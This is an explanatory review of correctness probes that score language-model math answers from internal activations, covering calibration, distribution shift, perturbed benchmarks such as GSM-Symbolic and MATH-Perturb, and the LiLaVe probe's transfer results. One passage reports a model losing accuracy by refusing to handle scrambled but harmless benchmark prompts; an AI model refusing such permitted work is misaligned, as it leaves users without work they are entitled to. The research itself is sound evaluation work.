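# How answer-correctness probes hold up on harder and altered benchmark problems

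## What a correctness probe measures and how a benchmark is shifted

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes some of these activations as input and predicts whether the finished answer is right. A verifier is any model trained to score the correctness of answers, including both probes and separate language models that read the written solution. Developers use these scores to decide which answers to release, which a person should check, and which of several attempts to keep.

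Researchers usually train a probe on one benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Users then apply it to other problems, which are often harder or worded differently. Several different things can change between the benchmark and the new problems, and whether a score of 0.9 still means the same thing depends on which of them do.

Most of this work builds on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with a verifier that is itself a fine-tuned language model. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem, had the verifier score them and kept the top one, which helped about as much as making the solving model 30 times larger. Verifiers much smaller than the solver still worked well, so they suspected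 that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues. Such cues may not work on a different set of problems.

### Building a probe

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) describe a typical correctness probe, LiLaVe, in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*. They sampled 5,000 answers to 1,000 training questions from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, using a mix of randomness settings to get both right and wrong answers. A program labelled each final answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. For each of the last 16 tokens of an answer, they stored the activations at five layers, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. This gave 80 vectors per answer, or 400,000 labelled training rows in total.

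The simplest classifier for such rows is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the products, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The user reads $p$ as the probability that the answer is right. Piotrowski and colleagues tried logistic regression and a small neural network, but chose a collection of decision trees because it performed best. They averaged its 80 outputs into one score per answer.

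Researchers can choose which of a model's activations a probe reads. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) show the model its own solution in a second pass, ask for a yes-or-no verdict, and record activations at the point where the verdict would come. They take these from the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and keep the 32 heads that best separate right from wrong answers in the training data. They then fit a network with one hidden layer to these heads' activations five times and average the results. The second pass also provides a baseline that needs no training, the self-judgement score, which is the probability the model gives to "yes" at that same point.

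The correctness labels are less reliable than is usually assumed. They depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as right. Cobbe and colleagues pointed this out, though Piotrowski and colleagues think it is rare. Correct answers can also be marked wrong. GSM8K's numerical answers are easy to compare, but MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high-school competitions, has answers such as fractions and polynomials, and Gulati and Wunder's matching rule misses some equivalent forms. They also dropped 1,682 of 63,876 records, including answers that ran out of space before they finished. A probe therefore learns to predict which answers a grading program marks as correct, within a filtered set. This is close to predicting correctness, but how close can vary between benchmarks. Because a model's own assessment of its answer usually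 agrees with the truth, Gulati and Wunder note that their data cannot show which of the two the probe detects.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC (AUC in some papers) is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score doesn't change AUROC. The two answers usually come from different problems, so a probe can get a good AUROC partly by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't require telling correct from wrong attempts at the same problem.

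AUROC also averages over every amount of checking, including amounts that few people could manage. Suppose a reviewer checks the lowest-scoring fraction $m$ of all answers. Gulati and Wunder prove that the share of errors caught, averaged over every $m$ from 0 to 1, equals $\pi_0/2 + (1-\pi_0)\,\mathrm{AUROC}$, where $\pi_0$ is the proportion of answers that are wrong. AUROC therefore gives checking 80% of the answers as much weight as checking 5%. In one of their tests, with the open model Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the probe's AUROC was 0.858 and the self-judgement score's was 0.873, a difference within the noise. When only the lowest-scoring 5% of answers were checked, however, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the self-judgement score caught 31%.

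Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies: of the answers scored 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

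$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\bigr|$$

A good ECE doesn't imply a good AUROC, or vice versa. A probe that gives every answer 0.9, on a set where 90% of the answers are right, has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Conversely, Gulati and Wunder fit one variant of their probe by logistic regression with balanced class weights, as if half the answers were right. This suits their purpose because they only need a ranking, but the probe's output would need further adjustment before it could be read as a probability.

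### New inputs, new base accuracy, a changed relation

When a probe moves from its training data to other problems, three things can shift.

In **covariate shift**, the problems change and so do the activations, but any given pattern of activations still goes with the same chance of a correct answer. An ideal probe would need no adjustment. A real probe learns its weights from the range of activations in its training data and has to extrapolate outside that range. Its AUROC can also change simply because the new set contains more or fewer borderline cases.

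**A change in base accuracy.** Base accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are correct on a given set of problems. In the pure case, called label shift, only this share changes, and correct and incorrect answers each look the same as they did before. The probe still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones as well as it did, but it loses calibration, meaning its predicted probabilities no longer match how often the answers are correct.

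Under **concept shift**, the same activations go with a different chance that the answer is correct. Suppose a probe has learned that long solutions tend to be wrong, which may well be true for school problems. On competition problems, nearly every correct solution may be long. Length then no longer predicts wrong answers, or even predicts correct ones, and AUROC falls, possibly below 0.5.

People tend to underestimate how much a change in base accuracy worsens a probe's results, because the probe itself stays the same. For example, a probe might accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones when it scores 1,000 answers from an easy set and 1,000 from a hard one.

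| | Base accuracy 90% | Base accuracy 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 810 of 900 | 450 of 500 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 100 | 150 of 500 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 3.6% | 25% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 88% | 80% |
| AUROC of the verdicts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE, with scores calibrated on the easy set | 0 | 0.30 |

Acceptance by the probe multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.3, or three. On the easy set, this raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, so about one accepted answer in 28 is wrong. On the hard set, it raises them from even to only 3 to 1, so one accepted answer in four is wrong, even though the probe discriminates equally well on both sets.

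The ECE in the last row comes from assigning a probability to each verdict. On the easy set, 96% of accepted answers and 56% of rejected ones are right, so a calibrated probe would output 0.96 and 0.56. On the hard set the true shares are 75% and 12.5%, so both scores are far too high. The same arithmetic applies to scores in between. For example, an answer that should score 0.8 on the easy set should score about 0.31 on the hard one. In the logistic formula, the weights $w$ are still right and only the constant $b$ is wrong.

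A verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is a poor guide in either column. On the easy set it is 88%, lower than the 90% the verifier would get by accepting every answer.

### Benchmarks made by altering problems

Researchers can study such shifts with perturbed benchmarks, which are made by altering the problems in a known benchmark. Their builders wanted to test whether language models reason or recite, since GSM8K is public and may have leaked into training data. These benchmarks are useful for studying probes because each provides new problems that differ from the originals by a roughly known amount.

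GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), turns 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. Names and numbers become variables, with conditions attached so that the answer still comes out sensibly (a division must leave no remainder, for instance). Fifty draws from each template give 5,000 problems. Harder versions add clauses, one in the variant P1 and two in P2. Here is a P2 problem, lightly reworded, with the added clauses in italics:

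> A hotel charges 60 cents a minute for phone calls. After the first 10 minutes, the rate falls to 50 cents. *After the first 25 minutes, it falls to 30 cents. Guests whose bill exceeds 10 dollars get 25% off.* What does an hour-long call cost?

Without the italicized text, the answer is 31 dollars. With the second price cut it is 24, and with the discount it is 18. The wording barely changes, but the solution gets longer and has more places to go wrong.

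Another variant adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-PLUS*, altered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems in eight ways each. In one of these problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each, which earns her 18 dollars. The variations:

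- swap in other numbers of the same length
- add digits, so that 16 eggs become 1,600
- turn whole numbers into fractions or decimals
- add a further step
- reverse the question (she earned 18 dollars, so what did an egg cost?)
- reword the text
- insert a distraction
- delete a fact that the solution needs

The labelling scheme that probes rely on doesn't work for the last of these, because the right response is to point out that something is missing, so there is no final number to check.

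For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of 279 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark. Both versions make small edits, but the original method still works only on the simple one. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random to give talks, and the chance that the three sit side by side is 1/12. In the hard version the talks have an order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third, so the chance is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version right in 10 of 20 attempts, and in some of its failures it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

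That kind of failure should worry anyone who relies on a probe, because the model works smoothly through a familiar solution and its activations may well resemble those of a right answer. If they do, the relation between activations and correctness has changed, even though the text of the problem is almost the same.

### How solvers fared in 2024, and how they fare now

In 2024 the alterations hurt. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for three small open models and two of OpenAI's:

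| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | P1 | P2 | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Li and colleagues found the same on GSM-Plus, where GPT-4 fell from 93% to 86% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 74% to 61%, while people did slightly better on the altered problems than on the originals. On MATH-Perturb, o1-mini scored 94% on the original problems, 95% after simple changes and 78% after hard ones.

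Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models do not truly reason, but their evidence from changing names and numbers was weak. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty, and found a significant change in only eight. They also showed that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, and that accounting for number size removes the effect in four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their result would not be significant under a test that treats the 100 original problems as a sample. At an accuracy of 87%, the standard error on 100 problems is more than three points. But Długosz and colleagues did not examine the variants with extra or irrelevant clauses, where the small models lost 20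 to 65 points, which is too much to dismiss as statistically insignificant.

Milder changes mostly have little effect on newer models' accuracy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%, with 18 problems newly wrong and 5 newly right. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used about 4,500 new alterations of the same 100 seed problems. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed accurate under rewording, typing errors and irrelevant context, even in large amounts, but the older GPT-4o mini became much less accurate when irrelevant sentences were added. All four models tested had trouble with instructions that contradicted the task. When a question had an impossible premise, the three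 commercial models pointed out the problem less than a tenth of the time and otherwise calculated a number.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is a harsher test that scrambles the text of problems from the AIME, an American competition exam, without changing the mathematics. It reverses the words, weaves two problems together or writes the text along a zigzag, and explains the rule each time. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54% for open-weight models. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mostly because the model refused to handle the scrambled prompts. Counting refusals as wrong answers is reasonable when ranking models, but it would be a serious problem in a probe's training data, because the probe could score well by detecting refusals.

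The same altered benchmark is a large shift for one model and hardly any for another. With the probe from the worked example, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 5% on the original problems to 32% on P2 for Gemma 2 9B, and from 1.4% to 2.1% for o1-preview. Probes need access to activations, so the experiments by Piotrowski and colleagues and by Gulati and Wunder used open models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. Models of that size have lost the most accuracy when a clause is added to a problem.

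### When the solver falls and the verifier does not

The accuracies in the last few paragraphs all measure solvers, not verifiers. A model given problems that are too hard for it may also get worse at judging whether its answers are right, but that needs separate evidence.

In Gulati and Wunder's measurements, probes ranked answers better on the benchmark where the solver made more errors. Llama 3.1 8B got 18% of its GSM8K answers wrong and 49% of its MATH answers, yet a probe fitted on each benchmark's own training problems had an AUROC of 0.813 on GSM8K and 0.865 on MATH. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern. Llama's self-judgement score, which involves no fitting, had nearly the same AUROC on GSM8K (0.697) and MATH (0.696) despite the higher error rate on MATH.

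The rise should be interpreted cautiously. The MATH runs also used lower numerical precision and allowed longer replies, so the benchmark is not the only difference. MATH problems range from easy to very hard, which makes answers easier to rank across problems. Training a probe also requires wrong answers, and Gemma produced few on GSM8K, where it got 94% right. Still, a solver can lose 30 points of accuracy without its right and wrong answers becoming harder to tell apart.

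New wording may also leave the solver's accuracy unchanged but move the activations to a region where the probe's weights no longer fit. Piotrowski and colleagues' GSM8K probe performs almost as well when names and numbers are changed, but its performance drops more on the longer P2 problems. Nobody could have predicted the size of that drop from the solver's accuracy alone.

Diagnosing why a probe fails on a new dataset requires the base accuracy on that dataset and two AUROCs. One is for the frozen probe, trained on the old data and applied unchanged, and the other is for a refitted probe, trained from scratch on the new data. If the frozen probe ranks answers as well as the refitted one but its probabilities are off, the likely cause is a change in base accuracy. If the refitted probe does well and the frozen one does badly, the activations still contain the information, but the old weights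 don't pick it up. If both do badly, the information may be gone, or the probe may be too small a classifier to extract it.

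## A GSM8K probe on longer symbolic variants

Piotrowski and colleagues trained LiLaVe on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to GSM8K training questions. Its AUROC in ranking the same model's answers was 0.86 on GSM8K's test questions; 0.84 on GSM-Symbolic problems, which have new names and numbers; and 0.78 on P2 problems, which have two added clauses.

LiLaVe's classifier consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree puts an activation vector through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether its 1,207th number exceeds 0.3, and outputs a value that depends on the results. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. To decide which activations to use, Piotrowski and colleagues trained separate classifiers on five layers and on each of the first and last 32 tokens of an answer. The last tokens worked best, and the choice of layer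 hardly mattered. Once the activations are stored, LiLaVe scores 1,319 answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, whereas a language-model verifier took almost 20 minutes on a data-centre chip.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained LiLaVe on GSM8K's training set and applied it unchanged to both variants. They specify this training set for the experiments that use LiLaVe to improve answers, and the AUROCs very probably come from the same probe. They also kept the same prompt, with the same eight worked examples, so a change of format can't explain the lower AUROC on P2.

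### Scores that needed no training fell too

Piotrowski and colleagues compared LiLaVe with four other ways of scoring Llama's answers.

| Score | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | P2 | Change from GSM-Symbolic to P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| Outcome reward model, DeepSeekMath data | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Outcome reward model, Mistral data | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.12 |
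| Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 | −0.15 |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The two outcome reward models are language models that read the written solution. Each started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on more than 250,000 solutions, written by Mistral 7B for one and DeepSeekMath 7B for the other. RLHFlow, the developer, reports in its model card *Llama3.1 8B ORM Mistral Data* that using the Mistral-trained version to choose among 1,024 of Mistral's answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 90.1%. The token-probability score is the sum of the log probabilities Llama gave to the last few tokens of its answer. Self-reported confidence is Llama's rating of its answer from 1 to 10.

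LiLaVe's AUROC fell the least on P2 and was the highest there, even though LiLaVe was trained on only 5,000 answers. The last two rows, token probabilities and self-reported confidence, are more informative about the cause, because neither score has fitted weights that could be specific to GSM8K. For token probabilities, Piotrowski and colleagues even chose how many tokens to add up separately for each dataset to get the best AUROC. Both scores still fell by more than LiLaVe's. Llama's P2 answers are therefore harder to rank even without a trained probe, and this could account for all of LiLaVe's loss.

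A refitted probe would settle the matter, but Piotrowski and colleagues report none for P2.

The size of LiLaVe's fall is also uncertain because the AUROCs are reported without error bars. The self-correction runs described below used 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions and 500 P2 questions. If the AUROCs were calculated from one answer to each of these questions, and Llama got about a third of the P2 questions right, the fall of 0.06 is a little over two standard errors. That calculation assumes the questions are independent, but many share a template. Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates for this reason when they re-analysed solvers' accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, and doing the same here would probably widen the margin of error. The 0.02 difference between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic is too small to interpret, especially as both outcome reward models moved in the opposite direction.

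### How a probe can stay right and lose AUROC

AUROC depends on the mix of answers as well as on the probe. Suppose a perfectly calibrated probe outputs each answer's exact chance of being right. In one set, half the answers have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In another, the chances are 70% and 30%. Half the answers are right in both sets, but the probe's AUROC is 0.90 on the first and 0.70 on the second.

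In the 90/10 set, nine-tenths of the right answers and one-tenth of the wrong ones get the high score. A random right answer beats a random wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they tie with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.81 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.18 = 0.90$$

For the 70/30 set, the same sum is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Every probability the probe gives is correct in both sets, but its AUROC differs by 0.20 between them. This difference comes from covariate shift alone, and retraining on the same information could not recover it.

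Medical statisticians know this problem well because they often test a risk score from one hospital on patients at another. They call AUROC the c-statistic and the range of patients the case mix. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a heart-disease model whose c-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every extra five years in the standard deviation of patients' ages. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examined a statistical test that used only the change in c-statistic to detect differences between two populations. The test raised a false alarm when only the case mix had changed, and it missed a real weakening of the predictors when a more varied case mix offset it.

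LiLaVe's results show a similar effect. Piotrowski and colleagues tested single-position classifiers on GSM8K answers that Llama had sampled at different temperatures, where a higher temperature means more randomness. With the same questions and classifiers, raising the temperature of the test answers from 0 to 1.1 raised average AUROC by 0.10 to 0.13, whatever the temperature of the training answers. Changing how the solver sampled its answers therefore moved AUROC about twice as much as adding two clauses did. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that more randomness produces errors that are easier to spot.

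P2 may well have a narrower range of difficulty than GSM8K, because two extra clauses on every problem leave few that are trivial for Llama. A high AUROC is easiest to reach when a probe can compare easy problems with hard ones. The GSM8K figure also covers all 1,319 test questions, while GSM-Symbolic comes from only 100 of them, so the AUROC on those 100 originals would be a cleaner comparison. Piotrowski and colleagues used only the standard length and P2, but Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a version with one clause removed and another, P1, with one added. Testing a frozen and a refitted probe on all four lengths of the same templates would show whether the gap between the two probes widens as problems get longer.

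Several other explanations for the fall remain untested:

- **Length.** P2 solutions run longer even when they are right, which would mislead a probe that takes length as a sign of error. A decision tree also can't extrapolate: once a number lies beyond the tree's last cut-off, larger values make no difference to the output. If some activations track length, the trees may treat most P2 solutions alike.
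- **Different errors.** A solver that overlooks the discount in the hotel problem may work as smoothly as one that applies it, and the last 16 tokens may then show no sign of trouble.
- **Larger gaps between reading and solving.** Llama may be confident about each step of a P2 solution while having misread the problem, which would also explain why token probabilities did so badly.

Some evidence for the length explanation comes from a different kind of model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run their activations through the same layers repeatedly. On GSM8K, three measures of length alone gave an AUROC of 0.687, and activations alone gave 0.745. Adding activations to length and confidence measures raised AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797, so activations contained information that those measures missed. The length figure may be too high, because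 length partly depends on the label. The author cut each solution off before its final answer, and on GSM8K cut it earlier if the correct number had already appeared. Piotrowski and colleagues report no length baseline for LiLaVe.

### Gemma and Phi behave differently

Piotrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller solvers, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3.5-mini, each with its own probe. They also ran Phi's finished answers through Llama and applied Llama's probe to the resulting activations.

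| Answers written by | Activations from | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Phi | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Llama | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Gemma's probe shows no fall on P2, but this result probably rests on very few correct answers, which would make it a weak counterexample. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on P2 at 1.3%, or 4.5% for the instruction-tuned version. At those rates, 500 problems would yield about 7 to 22 correct answers, and an AUROC of 0.84 would have a standard error of 0.05 to 0.10. The correct answers may also come from a few easy templates, in which case the probe would only have to recognise those templates.

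Having too few wrong answers causes the same difficulty. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) compared ordinary probes with ones that follow a model's activations through its reasoning, holding out one category of MATH problems at a time. Accurate models made as few as six to eight errors in a category, and few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant. The exception was Gemma 4 12B, which made at least 149 errors in every category and for which the comparison was significant in all seven.

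There is a more basic objection to comparing Llama's 0.78 with Gemma's 0.84. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that each model gets different questions wrong, so detecting each model's errors is a different classification problem. Obvious errors are easier for a probe to detect. Each solver's scores can reasonably be compared across datasets to see whether its probe gets worse, with the caution about case mix, but comparing scores between solvers doesn't show which probe is better.

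This objection doesn't apply to the last two rows, because both probes score Phi's answers. On GSM-Symbolic, Phi's own probe fell to 0.79 while Llama's stayed at 0.83. Phi's answers therefore still contained enough information to reach 0.83, so the new names and numbers must have hurt something specific to Phi's probe or Phi's activations. On P2, the two probes came within 0.02 of each other. Llama's probe lost 0.07 on Phi's answers, about as much as on Llama's own, so the drop doesn't depend on Llama having written the solutions.

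Llama's probe was also trained only on solutions that Llama wrote, yet it ranks Phi's solutions about as well as Phi's own probe does. Much of what it detects must therefore be recoverable from the question and the solution, and need not be an internal sign of uncertainty that arises while a model works on a problem.

Moving a probe onto another model's activations can fail completely. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe transferred to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B reached an AUROC of only 0.53 on MATH, even after an adjustment for the new model. A probe trained directly on GPT-OSS reached 0.79, so the model's activations did contain information about correctness. Having Llama reread the answers, as Piotrowski and colleagues did, avoids translating between two models' activations but requires an extra pass through Llama.

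### Transfer works from GSM8K but not back

Piotrowski and colleagues also trained LiLaVe on each of three benchmarks and tested it on the others, with Llama as the solver throughout. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH and a set of computer-generated linear equations with whole-number solutions, such as −78 = 30*r* + 150 − 78.

| | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on linear equations | Tested on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
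| Trained on GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Trained on linear equations | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Trained on MATH | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Better of the two untrained scores | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Each column covers one test set, so figures within a column can be compared directly. The diagonal shows probes trained and tested on the same dataset, the refitted comparison that P2 lacks. The GSM8K probe comes within 0.04 of the diagonal figure on MATH and within 0.06 on linear equations. The MATH probe falls 0.14 short of it on GSM8K and 0.40 short on linear equations, where it does little better than guessing.

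The bottom row gives the better of two untrained scores, token probabilities and self-reported confidence, on each benchmark. The probe trained on GSM8K beats the untrained score on both benchmarks it wasn't trained on. The other two probes do worse than the untrained score on every benchmark they weren't trained on, although on GSM8K and the equations that score benefits from a token count chosen to suit the dataset. Piotrowski and colleagues describe LiLaVe's transfer between datasets as excellent, which is fair only for the probe trained on GSM8K.

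This probe scores higher on competition problems (0.84) than on school problems with two more clauses (0.78), probably in part because MATH problems vary widely in difficulty. In the medical case, a more varied population similarly hid that the predictors were weaker. Without the refitted probe's 0.88 for comparison, the 0.84 would look almost like perfect transfer.

Piotrowski and colleagues used about 5,000 answers for each benchmark, so the quantity of data can't explain why GSM8K makes a better training set than MATH. They don't test any other explanation, but their set-up suggests a few.

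Prompt format is one possible explanation. The worked examples in the MATH prompt end with a stock phrase that gives the final answer and expresses hope that it is correct. Llama tends to copy such endings, so much of a MATH probe's training data consists of activations over the same few words. GSM8K's examples end with a short statement of the answer, so the last 16 tokens often include part of the final calculation. The equations come with no worked examples. A probe that relied on the stock phrase would fail on both GSM8K and the equations. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the GSM8K probe has the same mismatch in reverse and still works.

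The MATH probe may also have learned to recognise hard problems. When Piotrowski and colleagues trained classifiers on single tokens, even the first few tokens of an answer predicted correctness better than chance, most clearly on MATH. Llama has not started solving the problem at that point, so the classifier must be using the question, perhaps its topic or difficulty. That would help a great deal on a benchmark that mixes easy algebra with hard geometry, but very little on linear equations, which are all of one kind. The AUROC of 0.53 is consistent with this. Testing whether the MATH probe can rank several answers to the same problem would separate recognising correct answers from recognising hard problems.

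The relation between confidence and correctness can reverse from one benchmark to another. On GSM8K, higher probabilities over the last few tokens go with correct answers. On the linear equations, AUROC drops below 0.5 when the score covers only the last one to eight tokens, so answers with more confident endings are more often wrong. This is concept shift, and a probe that learned to rely on such confidence on GSM8K would tend to misjudge answers to the equations. The 0.81 in the table comes from a score over a longer stretch of tokens.

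Two later papers bear on the asymmetry. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, an ordinary probe trained on MATH reached only 0.63 on GSM8K within the same model. LiLaVe reached 0.72, but the ordinary probe read the activations after 128 tokens, when many solutions would still have been unfinished. A second probe, which described each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples, reached 0.75. Both probes were trained on MATH, so at least part of the ordinary probe's poor result came from how it represented the activations rather than from the training problems.

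*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports more favourable results. It uses a small neural network as a probe to decide when a model should give up on a problem, and measures accuracy on the remaining answers. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench's olympiad-level problems as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K left a slightly larger gap, but still beat every baseline. This asymmetry matches LiLaVe's results in direction but not in size. The paper suggests that its probe detects general properties of correct solutions rather than dataset-specific cues, but LiLaVe's MATH probe is a reason to doubt that this holds for probes in general.

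### A threshold for every dataset

AUROC does not depend on a score threshold, but most uses of a probe require one. In conditional self-correction, Llama answers once at temperature 0 and LiLaVe scores the answer. If the score is below a threshold, a second prompt says that the solution is wrong and asks for a new one. Because the prompt says this even when the solution is right, Llama changes many correct answers to wrong ones. Asking Llama to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, while asking it to revise only the low-scoring ones produced clear gains on P2 and the linear equations and smaller gains on GSM-Symbolic and MATH.

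The best thresholds for the four datasets ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Piotrowski and colleagues picked them from accuracy curves for the same questions on which they report the gains. The gain on P2 therefore shows that the frozen probe still ranks answers well enough to help someone who already knows which threshold works. A threshold carried over from GSM8K could produce a smaller gain, or none. Piotrowski and colleagues say that users would have to tune the threshold to their data.

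There are two separate reasons why the best threshold moves. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $r$ the chance that a second attempt repairs a wrong answer, and $d$ the chance that it spoils a right one. A second attempt changes expected accuracy by $(1-p)r - pd$, which is positive when

$$p < \frac{r}{r+d}$$

Llama will probably repair fewer errors on harder problems, which would lower $r$ and therefore the cut-off for $p$. A lower base accuracy also changes what each score means.

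Suppose a probe is calibrated on an easy set with a base accuracy of 90%, and take made-up values of $r = 0.2$ and $d = 0.3$. A second attempt is worthwhile when $p$ is below 0.40, so the score threshold should also be 0.40. On a hard set with a base accuracy of 50%, let $r$ fall to 0.1, so that a second attempt is worthwhile only when $p$ is below 0.25. If only the base accuracy has changed for the probe, the true odds are one-ninth of the odds given by the score, and a true chance of 0.25 corresponds to a score of 0.75. The score threshold therefore has to rise from 0.40 to 0.75, even though second attempts have become less worthwhile.

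A user who left the threshold at 0.40 would retry only answers with less than a 7% chance of being right, which would miss most of the possible gain but do no harm. Moving from hard problems to easy ones is riskier. With a probe calibrated on the hard set and its proper threshold of 0.25, the user would retry easy-set answers with up to a 75% chance of being right, when only those below 40% are worth retrying. In either case, the user needs some graded answers from the new problems to find the right threshold, even if the probe's AUROC is perfect.

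A poorly chosen threshold does less harm with conditional majority voting. Llama again answers once at temperature 0, but if the probe's score falls below the threshold, it samples up to 256 more answers and returns the most common one. On GSM-Symbolic and the linear equations, this was more accurate than ordinary majority voting with the same number of generated answers, across a wide range of numbers of answers. Setting the threshold too high mostly wastes computation, because a vote is much less likely to overturn a correct answer than a prompt saying the answer is wrong. Setting it too low leaves errors that a vote might have fixed. This is the more likely mistake when a probe trained on easy problems scores hard ones too high.

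## New names and numbers compared with a new benchmark

LiLaVe's drop on P2 was reported without error bars or a refitted probe for comparison. Gulati and Wunder report both for a larger change, a move between GSM8K and MATH, and also report error bars for new names and numbers. They have Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each solve the problems and then judge their own answers. The probe and the self-judgement score both use that judging pass, so any difference between them comes from how the pass is read.

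### Reviewing a fixed share of the answers

The review budget $b$ is the share of answers, starting from the lowest-scoring, that a reviewer checks before release. Error recall $R$ is the share of all wrong answers that fall within that budget, and residual risk $\rho$ is the share of unchecked answers that are wrong. With $N$ answers and an error rate of $\pi_0$, there are $\pi_0 N$ wrong answers. Of these, $(1-R)\,\pi_0 N$ escape review, among $(1-b)N$ unchecked answers, so

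$$\rho = \pi_0\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

Gemma got 80 of 1,319 GSM8K answers wrong, an error rate of 6.07%. A 5% budget covers 66 answers. The 66 with the lowest probe scores include 39 of the 80 errors, a recall of 0.4875. This leaves a residual risk of 0.0607 × 0.5125 / 0.95, or 3.3%. Choosing the 66 by self-judgement score catches 21 errors and leaves a residual risk of 4.7%. Choosing them at random would catch about four and leave the error rate unchanged.

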